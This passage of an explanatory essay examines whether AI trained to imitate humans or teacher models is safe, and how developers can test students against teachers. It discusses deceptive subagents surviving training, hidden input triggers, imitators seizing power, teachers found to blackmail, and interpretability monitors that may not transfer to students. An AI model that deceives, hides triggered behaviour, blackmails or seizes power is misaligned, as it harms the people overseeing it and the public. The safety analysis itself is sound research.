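The second reply is that training would gradually weaken the subagent. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to always approve the simulation's answer, which, as Cohen and Hutter point out, takes no intelligence. A constant "yes" would work just as well and is simpler. The network could also put the subagent's weights to better use, such as handling unusual cases. The subagent can't protect itself, because it can only approve the answer or spoil the prediction, and spoiling it leads to a larger correction.

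How fast would this happen? Suppose the network's probability for the person's actual action is

p = g · h + (1 − g) · a

Here h is the simulation's probability for that action, a is the probability the subagent would give it, and g is the share of control the subagent leaves to the simulation. The loss is −ln p, and its gradient with respect to the weights that determine a is proportional to (1 − g)/p. If g is 0.999999 throughout training, the factor 1 − g multiplies that gradient by one millionth, and if g is exactly 1, the gradient is zero. The prediction loss therefore hardly removes the subagent's goals, though it does nothing to maintain them.

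Other parts of training can remove subagents. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, a weight that training doesn't otherwise update loses 0.001% per step. It would take about 69,000 steps to halve, and would lose only 0.15% over 150 steps, the length of Thinking Machines Lab's on-policy run. Real networks also use the same weights for several purposes, so an update that improves the simulation can accidentally disturb the subagent. Cohen and Hutter compare this with a network trained to identify the subjects of images and the artists of audio files, which gets worse at audio if training continues on images alone.

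The evidence from real models is mixed. Language models tend to lose skills that later training doesn't use. But *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained models to hide malicious behaviour, and standard safety training often failed to remove it, especially from the largest models. These experiments suggest that hidden behaviour can survive a good deal of further training, though they aren't evidence that imitation would produce it, since the researchers planted it.

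Cohen and Hutter say that their second reply is not conclusive, because it depends partly on the design of the network. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also gives reasons to expect less deception from predictors than from some other systems. Prediction is a simple objective, so training is more likely to instil it correctly, and a predictor may go longer without understanding its own situation. Deception therefore looks unlikely to arise and persist in an imitator trained for a long time from random weights. But a short fine-tuning run on a model that already contains a deceptive subagent could leave the subagent almost intact.

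### Unusual power, many copies and rare inputs

Even if all six replies succeed, the premises themselves may fail in situations unlike those in the training data.

A good imitator of an ordinary person might be unsafe if it gained far more power than any person has had. In a discussion of Cohen and Hutter's article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called Matthew objected that no human has ever controlled humanity because none has been able to. Matthew said there is "zero data" on what people would do with that ability, and thought some would certainly use it to rule over everyone else. Another commenter replied that people gain power gradually and care less about each further gain, so few would take risks to turn 10 million dollars into 10 trillion. Matthew guessed that at least a tenth of people would take the 10 trillion without broad consent if they could.

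The objection weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction. Even a tyrant would usually want people to rule, and both commenters were fairly confident that most people would not choose extinction. But an imitator could seize power by faithfully imitating an ambitious person, so the argument gives little reason to rule out tyranny. A comment on *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion of the same approach, adds that humans may not be safe in extreme circumstances, and that their imitations would share this problem. The training data also contain no examples of people in such circumstances, so the imitator may not behave as the person would.

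Matthew still expected imitators to be safe because he doubted they would become powerful enough to take over. He did not consider relying on this a sound long-term strategy, since a developer could make almost any design safe by keeping it weak.

Many fast copies of an imitator could be powerful even if each has only human abilities. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million years of human work in a year. Groups of people have taken control of whole countries, which no one could do alone, so what individuals have failed to do is a poor guide to what so many copies could do. Defenders of the argument expect many imitators to keep one another in check, as people do. This is plausible if they imitate different people, but copies of one model share its faults and may all make the same mistake when given the same input.

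Rare behaviour also becomes frequent when many copies of a model run. If a person would do something terrible in one decision out of a million, a million faithful copies, each making 1,000 decisions a day, would together do it about 1,000 times a day.

The argument is ambiguous about which behaviour is being compared with a human's. The second premise is that a catastrophic act would be easy to tell from human behaviour, which is true once the act has happened. The third is that an advanced imitator is hard to tell from a human, which people can judge only from the behaviour they have seen so far. An imitator that is good on average but catastrophic on one rare input could therefore satisfy both premises and still be dangerous. The conclusion follows only if the imitator is close to a human on every input, and low average loss does not establish that. Cohen and Hutter describe training as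 a powerful search for behaviour indistinguishable from a human's, but that search can correct only the differences that appear in training.

### Replacing the human with an AI teacher

Cohen and Hutter wrote about imitating humans, and the argument changes a good deal when the demonstrator is another AI system.

| Premise | Human demonstrator | AI teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The demonstrator would not cause a catastrophe | Supported by a long history, though no human has had the power to do it | Supported by a short period of use and whatever tests the developer has run |
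| A catastrophic act would be out of character | True of nearly everyone | True only if the teacher is safe |
| The student is hard to tell from the demonstrator | Difficult to check, because nobody knows a person's exact probabilities | Easier to check, because the teacher can score any output on any prompt |

Using a model instead of a person as the teacher strengthens only the premise that the student stays close to its teacher. A developer can give both models the same million prompts, including simulated emergencies, and compare their probabilities, whereas a person could not answer that many prompts. But closeness to the teacher is useful only if the teacher is safe. The same limit applies to a student that can consult its teacher, as in Cohen and colleagues' 2022 theorem.

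The premise that the demonstrator is safe loses most of its support when the demonstrator is a model instead of a human. Humans have many faults, but people have observed human behaviour for thousands of years and share much of the same psychology, while a new model may have existed for only a few months. Developers have already found blackmail and motivated reasoning in teacher models, and students picked up both from responses that did not openly show them. A teacher could have other faults that appear only in situations nobody has tested.

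The way developers train teachers adds to the concern. Cohen and Hutter regard reinforcement-learning agents that plan over the long term as a much greater extinction risk than imitators, because training makes these agents as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. In their work on KL penalties, Cohen and colleagues describe all the most advanced language models as reinforcement-learning agents. A student of such a model therefore imitates a system in the broad category that worries Cohen and Hutter. Such a teacher isn't necessarily a dangerous long-term planner, but a developer can't assume the student is safe just because it learned by imitation.

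Several of the replies to the six objections also become weaker:

- Against Krueger, Cohen and Hutter relied on the fact that humans never plan like perfect optimisers. A teacher trained for reward may come closer to doing so, which would make an extreme planner a better fit to its outputs.
- Against Branwen, they relied on humans having written the data and on human authors not knowing how to take over the world. In distillation, an AI wrote the data, and a teacher more capable than any human might know.
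- Against deceptive alignment, they relied partly on an imitator having little use for knowledge of its own situation. A student that predicts another AI, often one built much like itself, has more use for it. In on-policy distillation, the student's own outputs are part of its training data, so it can also observe what it wrote earlier.

The claim that training gradually weakens an idle subagent depends on how long training lasts and how the student is initialized, but not on who the demonstrator is. A student initialized from a trained model may already contain a fault before distillation starts.

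A student model can be called "aligned" without being safe. *Scheming AIs* (2023) notes that in Hubinger and colleagues' definition of deceptive alignment, "aligned" seems to mean aligned with the training objective, which need not serve human interests. In distillation, the objective is to match the teacher. A student that perfectly copied a deceptive teacher would count as aligned in this sense, even though it would behave well in tests and turn harmful when its teacher would.

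An imperfect student might fail to learn such a fault, or it might learn the tendency that causes it from the teacher's ordinary responses. Comparing the two models on familiar prompts would not show which had happened.

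## Checking a student against its teacher

A developer can test the student against its teacher by running both models on the same prompts, counting how often they disagree, and measuring how often each shows a given trait. The developer can then look for the prompts where the two differ most. If the student shows a bad trait more often than the teacher, swapping responses in the student's training data can help trace the cause.

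### Measuring disagreement

A developer can compare two language models by giving both the same text and comparing their predictions at every token position. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 altered copies of 19 open models with their originals this way. Most of the copies had been compressed, by methods such as rounding the weights or removing layers. The share of positions where a copy's most likely token differed from the original's was close to the average total variation between their predictions, with a median ratio of 1.05.

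KL was harder to interpret because the same value could mean four times as many changed tokens for one model and type of text as for another. A few tokens with very large differences can dominate the average. When Felicio compared pairs of copies measured on different models and texts, KL was lower for the copy with more changed tokens in 11% of cases, while total variation was lower for that copy in 1%. Total variation is therefore the better figure to report for showing how many decisions changed. The ratio was lower on computer code for two of the models, and it may also differ for distilled students, which Felicio's main comparison did not cover.

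A few thousand prompts are usually enough to check a common trait. If a teacher refuses 95% of harmful requests and its student refuses 94%, the gap is about twice its standard error with 4,000 prompts per model.

### How many outputs a clean test needs

Rare harm takes far more testing. If a student fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

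(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from ln 0.05, which is about −3. This is the rule of three, which drug researchers use for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that a drug may still have such side effects. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a certain reaction, the true rate could still be one in 500. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million outputs without a failure.

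It is harder still to show that a student is nearly as safe as a teacher that sometimes fails. Suppose the teacher produces one harmful output in a million on average, and the developer wants to show that the student's rate is at most two in a million. Testing 1.5 million outputs and finding none harmful would be enough, but a student exactly as safe as its teacher has only a 22% chance of passing that test. With 6 million outputs, the developer can allow up to six harmful ones and keep the upper confidence limit on the student's rate just under two in a million. The same student would pass this test 61% of the time.

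The calculation also assumes that the test catches every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that recorded no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If the program that grades a student's outputs misses half of the harmful ones, the upper limit doubles.

The outputs must also come from the kinds of prompts the student will receive in use. Sampling 3,000 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts gives three million outputs, but little evidence about other prompts.

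### Searching for the worst prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues get more information from a small test by measuring a probability for each prompt instead of recording a pass or fail. A model may refuse a request every time a tester tries it and still have a one-in-100-million chance of giving a particular harmful answer. If the tester writes out that answer, they can compute its probability in a single pass through the model.

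The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of prompts grows. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then −ln Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and it should shrink by another quarter with each further factor of ten. The forecast is then 10⁻⁴·⁵ for one prompt in 10,000 and about 0.3% for one in a million.

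When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method fits its trend to only the ten highest probabilities, so an unusual test set can make its forecast inaccurate.

A developer with access to both models can compute the probability that each assigns to the same harmful answer, given the same prompt. A safety claim has to limit the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's, and this method measures that ratio without waiting for either model to produce the answer. The method covers only harmful answers that someone thought to write down.

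Another approach amplifies the difference between the two models' logits to bring out rare unwanted behaviour, as in work by Aranguri and McGrath that Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) cite in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. A simple version adds the gap between the student's and teacher's logits to the student's own logits. If a harmful token has a probability of one in a million under the teacher and one in a thousand under the student, this raises it to about 50%, so a tester can find it in a handful of samples.

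These methods still miss a fault triggered by an input that the test never includes. Suppose a student misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular ten-digit number. Even if every test prompt included a random ten-digit number, three million prompts would have only a 0.03% chance of including the right one. The rule of three would remain correct for random prompts, but someone who knows the number could trigger the fault deliberately.

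Forecasting doesn't help, because it assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution. Amplification doesn't help either, because the two models may not differ at all until the number appears.

### Letting the teacher check every token

A developer who can keep the teacher running can remove the deviation altogether. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, describe a way to speed up a large model without changing the distribution of its outputs. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, developed the same idea independently. A small model, here the student, drafts text for the large one to check:

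1. The student drafts several tokens.
2. The teacher computes its own probabilities at all of those positions in one pass.
3. Working from left to right, the software accepts each token with probability T/S, or always if T is at least S. T and S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for that token.
4. At the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft. It draws a replacement from the tokens that the teacher favours more than the student does, in proportion to the difference.
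5. If it accepts the whole draft, it also samples one extra token from the teacher.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "yes" and "no". The teacher's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and the student's are 0.5 and 0.5.

| | Yes | No |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student drafts the token | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Software accepts the draft | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Software adds the token as a replacement | 0.2 | 0 |
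| Final output | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The software accepts every "yes", because the teacher gives that token a higher probability than the student does. It accepts a "no" with probability 0.3/0.5, or 60%, and replaces each rejected "no" with "yes". The final output has exactly the teacher's probabilities.

The same argument works for any two distributions. Accepted drafts contribute the smaller of T and S to each token's probability, and replacements contribute the rest of T. Since this holds at every position, complete outputs also follow the teacher's distribution. The student's quality affects only the speed, so the final output keeps any faults of the teacher but would be no more harmful than the teacher's own, even if the student constantly drafted harmful text.

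In the example, the software accepts 80% of drafts because the total variation between the models is 0.2, and the acceptance rate always equals one minus the total variation. Speculative decoding therefore gives a developer a running measurement of how far the student is from its teacher on real prompts. Leviathan and colleagues measured acceptance rates mostly between 0.5 and 0.9 for models roughly a hundredth the size of the large one, which implies a total variation of 0.1 to 0.5 per token. *TVP* (2026) describes training the drafting model to reduce total variation directly.

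The guarantee requires the teacher to process every output, so it doesn't extend to a developer who distils a model to run on a phone or to avoid paying for the teacher. The method saves time because a large model spends much of each step moving its weights through memory, so checking several tokens takes about as long as writing one. With an acceptance rate of 80% and five drafted tokens, each pass of the teacher yields about 3.7 tokens, but the total arithmetic rises by 63%. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, since *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) reports that acceptance falls for later tokens in a draft. Chen and colleagues made the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 2 to 2.5 times faster with a 4-billion-parameter drafter.

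The match is exact only up to hardware rounding, and some software only approximates it. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a widely used variant draws the replacement token from the teacher's full distribution. In the example, "yes" would then have a probability of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.64 instead of 0.7. This variant never makes a token more than twice as likely as the teacher does, but small excesses can multiply over a long output.

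### Using a student to explain its teacher

Distillation can also help audit the teacher. If a company keeps its model secret, an auditor can train a simple, readable student on the model's outputs and study the student instead. Tan, Caruana and colleagues did this in *Distill-and-Compare* (2017) for scores that predict risks such as crime or loan default. Their student adds up separate contributions from each feature of a person, such as age, and sometimes from pairs of features, so an auditor can plot how each one affects the score. They also trained a second model of the same kind on people's actual outcomes and looked for differences between the two.

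The method worked on scores whose design was partly known. The student exactly recovered the three weights in a simple formula for the risk that a person stopped by the New York police had a weapon. For a Chicago Police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting, the student received 16 features and relied only on the eight that the police said they had used.

They then examined COMPAS, a proprietary score of a person's risk of reoffending. Compared with the model trained on outcomes, the student assigned higher risk to African Americans and lower risk to white people. It also assigned low risk to people aged 18 and 19, which the outcomes did not support.

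These findings depend on how closely the student matched COMPAS, and the match was poor. The student's typical error was about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and more complex students did no better. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98. Tan and colleagues suspected that COMPAS used information missing from their data. If so, the student and the outcome model should tend to make large errors on the same people. For COMPAS they did, but the correlation was only about 0.1.

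Low fidelity undermines this kind of audit because the plots describe only the student. If COMPAS relied on a feature that the student lacked and that correlated with race, the student could assign that feature's effect to race. The scores might still differ between racial groups, but the auditor would explain the difference wrongly. Stanton and colleagues also call high fidelity crucial when researchers try to understand an opaque model by distilling it into a simpler one.

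### Comparing the models' internal workings

A student may give the same answers as its teacher but compute them differently. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, with its distilled student DistilGPT2, which has 82 million. The models had to continue a sequence of numbers scattered through a text. The researchers disabled one component at a time and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right number over a wrong one.

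| Job of the disabled component | Loss in teacher | Loss in student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Carrying them to the end of the text | 42% | 73% |
| Finding the last number, to work out the next | 35% | 78% |

The student relied much more on single components than the teacher did, and had fewer backups. It merged the work of two of the teacher's layers into one and dropped a component that detected repeated items. It also lost a part of the teacher that pushed towards a wrong answer, so some of the changes were improvements.

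Students in two other model families, including one student with 4 billion parameters, also lost more performance than their teachers when components were disabled. Haskins and Adams attribute this fragility to the students' smaller size, so other small models may share it. Disabling a component is an artificial form of damage. The experiment suggests that a student might perform worse than its teacher on unusual inputs or after further compression, but it does not measure either.

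Similar performance did not reliably indicate similar internal workings. On the number task, the student of another language model, BERT, was closer to its teacher in performance than DistilGPT2 was to GPT-2, but its internal similarity score was lower (0.89 against 0.95). This difference is larger than it looks, because even GPT-2 and BERT's student, which are not teacher and student, scored 0.77.

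Researchers can also compare a model before and after training. Minder and colleagues fed random web text to models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, and averaged the differences in their activations over the first five tokens. They translated these differences into words, and also added them to the model's activations to see how its output changed. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the words included "cat" and "kitty", although neither the web text nor the training data was about cats.

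An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general aim of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. This is encouraging for detecting traits passed on through apparently unrelated data, but only one of the 33 models had acquired its trait that way.

The signal weakened sharply when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data. With equal amounts of unrelated text and original data, the agent generally failed to identify the aim. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into an assistant left little or no trace. An inherited trait may therefore be much harder to detect in a student distilled on a wide range of prompts than the aim was in these models. The method also requires the student's weights from before distillation,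 and it cannot simply subtract a student's activations from those of a teacher with a different architecture.

### What matching outputs leave unchecked

Developers can't determine by comparing outputs whether safeguards that depend on the teacher's internal workings will also work on the student. Suppose a monitor checks one of the teacher's components for signs of deception. If the student lacks that component or combines it with another, the monitor may not work on the student, even if the two models give identical answers in every test.

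Comparing a student with its teacher also misses faults they share, such as recommending the same dangerous drug dose. Finding these faults requires an outside standard, such as a doctor's judgement or, in the audit of COMPAS, a record of who reoffended.
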